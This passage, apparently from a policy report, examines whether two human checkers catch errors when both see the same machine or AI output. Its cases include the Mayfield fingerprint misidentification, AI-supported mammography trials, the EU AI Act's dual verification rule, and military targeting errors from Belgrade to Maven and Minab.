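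On the other hand, Skitka's aid failed twelve times in four short flights, which gave students reason to distrust it. A warning system may work correctly for months before it fails, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when automation was consistently very accurate. A laboratory session also cannot reproduce years of quiet shifts with a trusted partner. Cymek's pairs checked less over time even within 48 minutes.

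Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that military services can use similar technology in very different ways, depending on their training, doctrine and certification. Even a perfect experiment on American crews might therefore be a poor guide to Russian or Chinese ones. I would rely more on general patterns, such as people checking less when an aid or a partner is there to check, than on any particular error rate.

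None of these experiments gives two trained watch officers the same false attack and measures how often both accept it. A useful one would use serving crews at their normal consoles, isolated from the live warning system because of what happened in November 1979. Some pairs would share one fused picture, others would have separate sources, and a third group of officers would work alone. Each officer would record a judgment before talking to the other. The false attacks would have to range from absurd to highly convincing, and the experimenters would also need to simulate real attacks to find out how many the pairs rejected.

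It would be fairly easy to show that two officers are less independent than the rule assumes, but very hard to show that the second one adds nothing, because that would take many more officers. In the earlier example, one officer accepts 10% of false alarms, a pair with independent errors accepts 1%, and a pair that shares a few very convincing alarms accepts 8.3%. For an 80% chance of distinguishing 8.3% from 1%, the experimenters would need about 130 separate judgments from each kind of pair. For the same chance of distinguishing 8.3% from the 10% of an officer working alone, they would need about 4,500 from each group.

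## How do civilian double checks fare when both checkers share a machine's output?

Nobody is likely to collect thousands of judgments on false nuclear alarms. But crime laboratories and hospitals routinely have a second person check results that a machine has proposed or marked, and they often learn later who was right. Their experience is mixed. A fingerprint search once led four experts to the same wrong man, but AI has helped breast screening find more cancers with fewer human readings.

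### The print on the blue bag

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a blue plastic bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI through Interpol. The FBI's computer searched the prints of more than 47 million people for the most similar ones. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, decided that the print belonged to the fourth of 20 candidates it returned from the criminal file. This was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had nothing to do with the bombing. His prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager.

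The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes how three more experts agreed with Green. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, formally verified the match. Michael Wieners, the unit chief, had already looked at the two prints on Green's screen and told him the comparison looked good. He later endorsed the match without a complete examination of his own. In May, after the FBI had arrested Mayfield, a court appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, who also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. That same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent two weeks in jail when the court released him to home detention.

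Examiners compare the points where ridges in a fingerprint end or split. Ten of the points that led the FBI to Mayfield later helped other FBI examiners identify Daoud. The inspector general thought such a close resemblance between two people's prints extremely unusual, but a computer that searches tens of millions of prints for the most similar ones is very good at finding unusual resemblances. Daoud's prints were not in the database, so every candidate was wrong. The search had selected a false match with a high θ in the earlier formula, meaning that many examiners would accept it.

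After finding about ten real similarities, the examiners began to see more in the blurred parts of the Madrid print because Mayfield's print had those details. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's at all. Green put this down to a separate touch, possibly by another person. Wieners said that this area gave him "heartburn from the get-go," but he accepted the explanation.

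FBI verifiers at the time always knew the examiner's conclusion before they started, so Massey knew that Green had declared a match. Verifiers hardly ever disagreed with examiners. Wieners, a unit chief since 2001, had never had to settle a dispute between the two in thousands of identifications. He admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but both returned them without a conclusion, saying they had not had enough time. Neither was the official verifier, so their doubts did not delay the identification.

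The inspector general did not find enough evidence to conclude that the verification procedure caused the error. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning, and colleagues said he would not have let another examiner's opinion sway him. Moses, who had no reason to fear contradicting a colleague at the FBI, made the same mistake. The inspector general also rejected the idea that the examiners had trusted the computer too much. The computer had given them a list of candidates to compare, and most such searches ended without a match.

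Moses's agreement is good evidence that the error could happen without pressure from colleagues, but much weaker evidence that his confirmation was independent. He knew he was reviewing an FBI identification, and he compared the same two prints that the search had brought together, much as an officer in another city might look at a copy of the same display.

The match did not convince everyone who examined it. The Spanish police compared the prints themselves and reported a negative result on 13 April. The FBI's examiners had not found out why when they repeated, two days later, that they were "absolutely confident." In May, three Spanish teams looked again and found seven similarities, along with differences they could not explain.

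But the FBI gave up its identification only after the Spanish police had found another suspect, Daoud. They had discovered documents with his name where several bombing suspects had blown themselves up, and his prints were on file because of an immigration violation. His right middle finger matched the whole print, including the upper left part. His thumb matched another print on the bag, one the FBI already knew was not Mayfield's. This evidence did not come from the FBI's database, so it could expose an error that comparing the same two prints again had not.

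### Hiding the first examiner's answer

According to the inspector general's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the FBI now has a supervisor choose the verifier, who must document a full examination on unmarked photographs. In its procedures, the FBI calls the verifier's conclusion independent, although the verifier still knows what the first examiner decided.

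The laboratory therefore added blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. It applies when a case rests on a conclusion about a single print, as Mayfield's did, because no second matching print supports that conclusion. An identification in such a case goes through both ordinary and blind verification.

The FBI takes care to hide the first examiner's conclusion from the blind verifier. The supervisor picks a verifier from another team, who is less likely to have overheard details of the case. The verifier gets photographs instead of database screens, because a screen would show that the computer had proposed the match. Blind verifiers also receive prints that the first examiner excluded or found inconclusive, so they cannot assume that every package contains a match. The inspector general had originally wanted the FBI to plant decoys, but staff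 found convincing ones difficult and slow to make. Examiners told the inspector general that they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion.

The FBI also required examiners to finish documenting the crime-scene print before looking at any candidate, so that the candidate could not influence how they saw the print. Disagreements remained infrequent, but every examiner interviewed for the follow-up had been involved in at least a few. This is a good sign, since a check that never produces a disagreement is probably catching few errors.

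Blind verification removes the influence of a colleague's opinion, but both examiners still see the same two prints. If the prints are so similar that most examiners would call them a match unprompted, a blind verifier probably will too. The Spanish teams rejected the match to Mayfield's print, so a blind verifier at the FBI might have as well, though nobody can know.

Such prints may be rare. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) tested 156 examiners on pairs of prints found by searching the FBI's newer and larger database. When the two prints came from different people, examiners wrongly declared a match only 0.2% of the time, and one participant made most of these errors. No two examiners wrongly matched the same pair. The test collected 14,224 responses on 300 pairs, or about 47 per pair, so if it had included a false match as persuasive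 as Mayfield's, more than one examiner would probably have made the error.

This is encouraging evidence for a second, separate examination of ordinary prints. It is less informative about the rare lookalike, which may not have been among the 300 pairs. Examiners made the opposite mistake, ruling out the true source, more often, and that mistake was more often shared. They made it in 4.2% of comparisons with the right person's print, and other examiners repeated 15% of those errors.

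### Two radiologists and one risk score

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray), according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026). In the program that *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* examined, neither radiologist knew the other's assessment, and a highly experienced colleague settled disagreements. Several countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain this kind of double reading easily.

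The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce the number of readings. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading without AI or to a system in which software first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the risk score for every examination and, for scores of 8 or more, the software's marks on suspicious areas.

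*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the software is designed to give each score to about a tenth of examinations. About nine in ten women in the AI group therefore had one human reader, which cut the number of readings by roughly 45%. When two radiologists read an examination, both could see the same marks and that the software had placed the examination among the riskiest tenth.

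The most important outcome was interval cancer, meaning cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI (about 82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (about 93 cases). The difference could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. That range excludes an increase of more than 20%, which the trial was designed to test for.

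Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard double reading, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (its specificity). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives figures from an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and called back 2.2% of women instead of 2.0%.

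The trial removed the second reader from most examinations, yet screening found more cancers without a higher rate of false alarms. This suggests that a second person does not always improve a check. One possible reason is that a radiologist and a computer program tend to miss different cancers, whereas two radiologists with similar training miss more of the same ones.

But MASAI compared two complete screening systems, so its overall results cannot show how often the software misled both readers of the same scan. It may have done so in some cases while preventing many more errors in others. A warning center that adopted AI might also make fewer errors overall, with both officers sharing a larger proportion of those that remain.

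### When the software is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can affect radiologists. In its experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suspicious. They believed that an AI had suggested a category for each one. After ten practice cases with correct suggestions, they rated 40 mammograms, 12 of which had wrong suggestions.

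| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Chance that two would both be wrong when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 64% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 30% |

The last column is a calculation, because the radiologists worked alone. It assumes that two readers who see the same wrong suggestion otherwise make errors independently. If some mammograms are harder than others, the true figures will be higher.

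Across all 40 mammograms, an inexperienced radiologist was wrong about 38% of the time. If two such radiologists made errors independently, both would be wrong 15% of the time. But their errors cluster on the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, so both would be wrong at least 22% of the time.

The experiment probably makes AI look worse than it would in a clinic, because three in ten suggestions were wrong. It also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap comes from right suggestions helping people.

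*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* offers a cleaner comparison, because nine readers assessed the same brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the software had wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Experience seems to have protected these readers better than those in the mammography experiment, but 30 ratings per group are too few to be sure.

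A radiologist can also read an image correctly and still follow a machine's wrong estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation from 2026, trainee radiologists received wrong estimates of a patient's cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had put the image in the right category, they changed their recommendation to fit the wrong estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the right recommendation, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. If two radiologists did this, a record of their final recommendations would show that they agreed, but not that both had read the image correctly.

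In the screening program described in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, every examination over one year was read by two radiologists who could see the same AI findings. This arrangement resembles two officers sharing one fused picture more closely than MASAI does.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports that several studies have found that AI makes readers agree more often. The researchers generally present this as a benefit, and it often is, but agreement is a poor measure of how well a double check works. Suppose two readers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and err independently. They will agree in 68% of cases and both be wrong in 4%. If they instead copy a program that is also right 80% of the time, they will always agree, and both will be wrong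 in 20% of cases. Copying a program that is right 99% of the time would reduce that to 1%. The readers always agree with either program, so a hospital needs to know how often both are wrong.

### Two people under the AI Act

Paragraph 5 of the EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires a double check of this kind for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. An organization may not act on an identification until two or more people have "separately verified" and confirmed it, and each of them must be competent, trained and authorized to do so.

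The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong identification could most easily lead to an arrest or a deportation in these settings, so the protection will depend heavily on how lawmakers use this exception. Amendments postponed the article's application to these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act does not cover systems used solely for military purposes, so it will not bind a missile-warning center.

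On an ordinary reading, "separately verified" means that each person must do the checking rather than simply sign below the other's name. The article does not require them to look at different evidence. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the EU AI Act, says the two may work for the same organization and one may be the person operating the system. It adds that an automatic record of their separate verifications in the system's log could be sufficient.

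One could argue for a stricter interpretation in which each person should at least compare the two faces, because someone who only reads the system's confidence score has not verified anything. The EU AI Act also requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias, and learning about this bias helped Skitka's crews somewhat. But even the stricter interpretation lets both people compare the same photograph with the same candidate.

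A check like the FBI's in the Mayfield case would probably satisfy the wording. Green ran the search and examined the prints, and Massey examined them separately and confirmed the match. Both were competent, trained and authorized. For such a check to catch a close lookalike, a law would have to require something the search had not supplied, such as a different photograph or evidence of where the person was at the time.

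### What hospitals have that a warning center lacks

Mistakes in screening eventually come to light. In MASAI, many of the women whose cancers were missed by both the software and the radiologists later received a diagnosis, so the trial could count those misses. A hospital can use such cases to check whether two readers tend to miss the same cancers and, if they do, pair them differently. Watch officers usually learn that an alarm was false, but they have never seen a real nuclear attack, so they cannot learn from experience how many real warnings they would reject. Exercises can partly fill this gap if the simulated attacks are realistic, which is hard to establish.

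When a radiologist wrongly suspects cancer, the woman has further tests before any treatment. These may include a biopsy, and they produce evidence that does not depend on the software's marks. If both readers miss a cancer, nobody orders those tests, so breast screening is much better protected against a shared false alarm than against a shared miss. A warning center needs the same protection against false alarms, and has it only if data from another sensor can show that the display is wrong before anyone acts.

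The most obvious difference is that the FBI had two months and watch officers have minutes. The extra time was valuable mainly because it allowed new evidence to arrive. The FBI spent part of it defending the identification, and the case turned when the Spanish police found Daoud. More time to think would therefore not be enough for watch officers. In a missile warning, they need further evidence to be available already, as the satellite data were in 1979.

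AI therefore may not improve missile warning as much as it improved screening in MASAI, and officers may not follow wrong suggestions as often as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did. The cause of the Mayfield error applies more readily to missile warning. A fingerprint search shows examiners the candidates that most resemble the print, and a warning computer alerts officers to signals that resemble an attack. Both systems filter out obvious errors, so the false results that reach a person are more convincing than average, and the second person sees the same ones.

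## What has happened when several reviewers checked the same target picture?

Military reviewers may have weeks to check a bombing target, while an air-defense crew may have a minute to decide whether an aircraft is hostile. Both have made fatal mistakes, of different kinds, after several people had looked at the target. A stale database describes a place as it used to be. A wrong track is a real moving object that a computer or its crew has misidentified. In a wrong AI classification, a trained model puts a person or object in the wrong category, which can happen even if its data are current.

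| Case | What was wrong | Did AI play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | The crew misread a correct track | No |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | A wrong location, which stale databases failed to expose | No |
| Patriot losses, 2003 | Wrong tracks | Automated rules, not a trained model |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Wrong track | None reported |
| Lavender, Gaza, from 2023 | Wrong AI classifications, according to Israeli intelligence officers | The Israeli military disputes this |
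| School in Minab, Iran, 2026 | Stale database, according to US officials | Unclear |

### A street address in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 meters away. Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*.

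Intelligence officers had the headquarters' street address but needed precise coordinates. They checked three maps, but none showed the headquarters or the embassy's current site. One officer then estimated the position with a land-navigation method the military teaches for locating distant objects. The method is too imprecise for aiming bombs, and the position he identified was the embassy's.

The CIA reviewed the proposed target in three meetings, but nobody explained or questioned how the officer had found the building. The file therefore carried no caution about the location, and reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst at the national mapping agency had entered in a database. Tenet called this "circular." The comparison might have caught a mistyped digit, but matching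 coordinates could still point to the wrong building.

As a separate safeguard, the planners also searched several databases for embassies, hospitals, schools and other protected places near the target. The embassy had moved in 1996, but nobody had entered the move in any of the databases, so every one that listed the embassy still had the old site, about four miles away. The outdated entries disabled the check that would have exposed the original mistake, though they did not cause that mistake. Satellite images were a separate source, but they showed no flags, seals or clear markings to distinguish the building from an ordinary office.

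Some people outside the review knew where the embassy was, including American officials who had visited it at its new site and some CIA employees. The reviewers were not looking for an embassy, so nobody asked these people.

One intelligence officer, who learned of the proposal by chance, remembered reading years earlier that the headquarters was a block away from the chosen building. Three days before the bombing he called the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information supporting his doubt. He then left for training without managing to pass it on. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he found the building on that night's target list. He called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. The officers in Naples say they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the supply agency.

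The officer did what a second person is supposed to do, and he could do it because he had evidence the reviewers lacked. But he had no formal role in the review and no power to stop the strike. Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that even if the officer had succeeded, this would not have vindicated a review system that was not working.

The case is a poor guide to how often ordinary target reviews fail, because The Independent reported that this was the only target of the war the CIA had nominated, and Tenet admitted that the agency had no written procedure for the work. As in the Mayfield case, having time was not enough to prevent the error. The officer had located the building by mid-April, so the reviewers had about three weeks. One of the remedies Tenet announced was that the United States would ask other governments where their buildings were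 in future wars, which would have added a separate source.

### A missing reply from a friendly jet

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both people aboard. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the battery's computer had displayed the jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply, and fired in self-defense.

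The query was in principle a separate source, since it depended on the aircraft's transponder and not on the computer's classification of the track. But the investigators thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without the pilots knowing. A missile would not have answered either, so the missing reply did not show whether the track was an aircraft or a missile. The absence of launch detections by satellites in November 1979 had been much stronger evidence.

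The crew also had little access to the wider air picture. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The inquiry criticized the computer's criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those the crew might meet in Iraq. It also criticized the training for concentrating on recognizing threats rather than false alarms.

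Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. It also noted that the main fighting had involved about 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. If just one sortie in 5,000 had produced a track that looked like a missile, there would have been about eight false missiles, compared with nine real ones.

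The USS Gettysburg, an American cruiser, made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the ship mistook an F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman for an incoming missile and launched two missiles. One jet was lost and a second narrowly escaped, but nobody died, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

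The carrier and the cruiser belonged to the same group, so the people recovering the jets knew which aircraft were coming home, information that the cruiser's radar picture did not replace. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet," to warn of possible friendly fire, but Air Force Times (2025) reports that commanders saw the danger too late for the call to help. The Navy's 152-page investigation found a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's summary, which SeaWaves published, cites too few opportunities for integrated training, and The War Zone describes some of the problems as systemic. Because there were so many causes, we cannot tell from the incident how much the crew's shared picture contributed.

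### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and several of them remembered it descending toward the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, compared their memories with the data that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded. The data correctly showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code.

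The misidentification began when an operator briefly picked up a military code and associated it with the airliner. Fogarty thought the code had probably come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the airport the flight had just left, because the operator's equipment was still set to that area. The operator's report of an F-14 then spread over the ship's internal voice network. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and Fogarty concluded that stress and expectation had probably led some of them to distort the data unconsciously.

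In this case the crew shared a mistaken spoken report, not a faulty display. Anyone who ignored the report and compared two altitude readings a few seconds apart could have seen that the aircraft was climbing. Someone aboard suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the remark, but the firing sequence continued. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat, but he had no veto over the Vincennes.

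Fisher and Kingma (2001), in *Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters*, add that the combat system had changed the airliner's track number during the encounter and reused the old number for a distant American aircraft. That aircraft was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have received correct data about the wrong plane. If this happened, the system had made it easy to confuse the two aircraft, even though the data on each were correct.

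The Vincennes case shows that machines don't cause every group error. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel, on a ship with virtually no AI. A second person who read the existing data without being told what to expect would have helped more than a second data source. The Patriot crew had the opposite problem, because their display would have shown a missile however carefully they read it.

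### Twenty seconds per target

Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that the Israeli military used a machine-learning system called Lavender to pick out suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza (*'Lavender'*, +972 Magazine and Local Call, 2024). They said the system learned the characteristics of known militants, such as their patterns of communication, and scored other people in Gaza by how closely they matched. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

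The officers told Abraham that the military had checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found the system about 90% accurate. The military then approved general use of the results. The people marked in error included some with only a loose connection to an armed group and some with none, such as someone who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in the relevant roles. Reviewers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or check why the system had marked the person.

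Checking the target's sex could catch only one kind of error. Suppose the system marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and nine of those ten are men. The reviewer removes the woman and approves the other nine mistakes along with the 90 correct choices. A second reviewer who also checks only for sex will approve the same nine men, however careful he is. To find them, a reviewer would need evidence about each man that the system had not already used, or would at least need to check whether the system's evidence was about him.

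The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It added that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that each one met the legal definitions.

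Part of this dispute may come from the difference between written rules and wartime practice, since analysts could have had orders to make a full examination and still spent 20 seconds on it. But the two sides also contradict each other about what Lavender is. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find unknown militants from known ones, which gives the officers' account some support. Still, that account, including the 10% error rate, comes from six anonymous officers rather than an audit. Without the military's records, outsiders can't tell how many people the reviewers wrongly approved or how many wrong suggestions they rejected.

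### What Maven puts on the screen

The main American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes its map-based display, which combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. AI models search the images and draw a yellow box around a possible target. A user can then select the target, compare the available weapons, order the strike and watch the result, all in one program.

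The Pentagon has quickly expanded its use of the Maven Smart System during the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who said the system had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. Another official credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

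Analysts are still responsible for validating the AI's labels, and CSIS says the software makes this quick and straightforward. CSIS does not mention any requirement for a second reviewer or a separate source. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time available to review targets was "exceedingly small."

The length of a review can't be inferred from the pace of the strikes alone. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about one every four minutes, but many people work in parallel, and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps ran its targeting with Maven and about 20 people, work that took more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people each worked twelve hours a day on the daily average of 342 targets, they would have 42 minutes of labor per target, or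 21 minutes for each of two reviewers. On the first day of the war, with more than 1,000 targets, each reviewer would have had about seven minutes per target. Central Command surely used more than 20 people, but the calculation suggests how cutting staff can leave no time for a second check.

Maven could make cross-checking better as well as worse. Analysts used to collect information from disconnected systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. A reviewer can now compare a radar image with drone video in moments. But Palantir's documentation describes a "live, synchronized view," so two reviewers who open the same target will see the same label, and any error in it, unless one of them checks the data behind it.

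According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data reported in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30%. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then, so these figures should not be applied to the war in Iran. Bad weather still matters for double checks, however, because cloud that causes the model to mislabel an object also obscures the image a reviewer uses to look for the mistake.

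Maven's language functions, which answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action, depended on one company's model, Anthropic's Claude. After a dispute with Anthropic, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had been "single-threaded" on one vendor and never would be again. Using several suppliers would protect the department against losing one of them, but less well against wrong answers, because the errors of different companies' models were strongly correlated in Spiro's forecasting study.

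In February 2024, after attacks in Iraq, Central Command first publicly credited Maven with helping to find targets for particular strikes. Airwars reports that the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from the attacks. The casualty does not establish that Maven misidentified anything, since civilians can be near a correctly identified target.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, a strike destroyed an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted at least 175 dead. Several news organizations have since reported, citing US officials, that American forces were responsible.

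The building had once been part of a neighboring military compound. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers had also been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and the walls painted blue and pink. But according to people briefed on the investigation's preliminary findings, the target data Central Command received from the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building as military. Officers there reportedly used the data to create the coordinates without checking the data against current images, as Just Security recounts.

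The error was therefore more like the outdated embassy listing in Belgrade than a wrong track. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

Separate sources were much easier to reach than in Belgrade, where the embassy looked like any other building from above. An Associated Press analysis in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* found that the school's civilian features were visible from the air before the attack. The school had also had an online presence for years. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets because the relevant computer systems did not exchange data.

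The targeting software may have warned its users. In July 2026, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency," and that this had contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that the alerts were built into the target-development platform. If the sources are right, reviewers did not have to suspect on their own that the intelligence was old, because they had received alerts about it. A warning about a particular outdated file should be more useful than the word "Verify" that Skitka's crews saw beside every instruction, but only if somebody has to resolve it before the target can go forward.

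Whether AI played any part is uncertain. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials attributed the strike to human error, and Just Security considers an AI cause unlikely. O'Connor mentions media reports of excessive reliance on AI. A model could have ranked the school as a target because of the old label, but a paper record with the same label would have been just as wrong. AI may also have contributed by helping commanders strike so many targets in a day that they skipped the checks. That fits the account of ignored alerts, though no published finding confirms it.

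*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) lists Minab after two American strikes in Afghanistan. The first killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the second killed ten civilians in 2021. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI could speed up such errors if it simply copied existing practice.

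The official findings could settle some of this. Investigators from outside Central Command submitted their findings to the command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, and that the military needed more time to examine them. On 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported the call for publication in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, so the public account of who reviewed the target and what each reviewer saw rests mostly on anonymous officials.

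## What does AI change in the warning picture?

Maven uses trained AI models to search images for targets. American missile-warning computers, as far as the public can tell, still combine sensor data using rules that people wrote. The Pentagon is working on more capable software. It could give two officers a clearer picture with fewer false alarms, but also leave them less able to notice when the picture is wrong.

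### What exists, what is planned and what people are guessing

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a workshop of 30 officials and outside specialists. It counts rule-based programs as "classic AI" and reports that the United States already uses them to combine early-warning data. The military was probably also exploring machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. It was unclear whether anyone was considering generative AI, such as ChatGPT or Claude, for nuclear command. Participants thought much of the existing equipment was too old to support new AI systems soon.

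This loose use of "AI" causes some confusion. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, a report on a 2025 debate between two specialists, describes nuclear command and control as off-limits to AI. But Saltini and colleagues say the automation already in use includes algorithms that combine raw sensor feeds and assess possible threats. Both descriptions can be correct if "AI" means trained models in the first and any automated analysis in the second.

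The commander of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission." Daryl Kimball quotes this in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) as a sign of growing danger. But the commander was describing the analysis of large streams of data, which Strategic Command does for many purposes besides missile warning. Three months later, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) said that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. It mentions that work has continued on cybersecurity for nuclear command systems.

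The public plans are more ambitious. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two projects. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Agahi describes the benefits of the Northrop software as conditional on its success.

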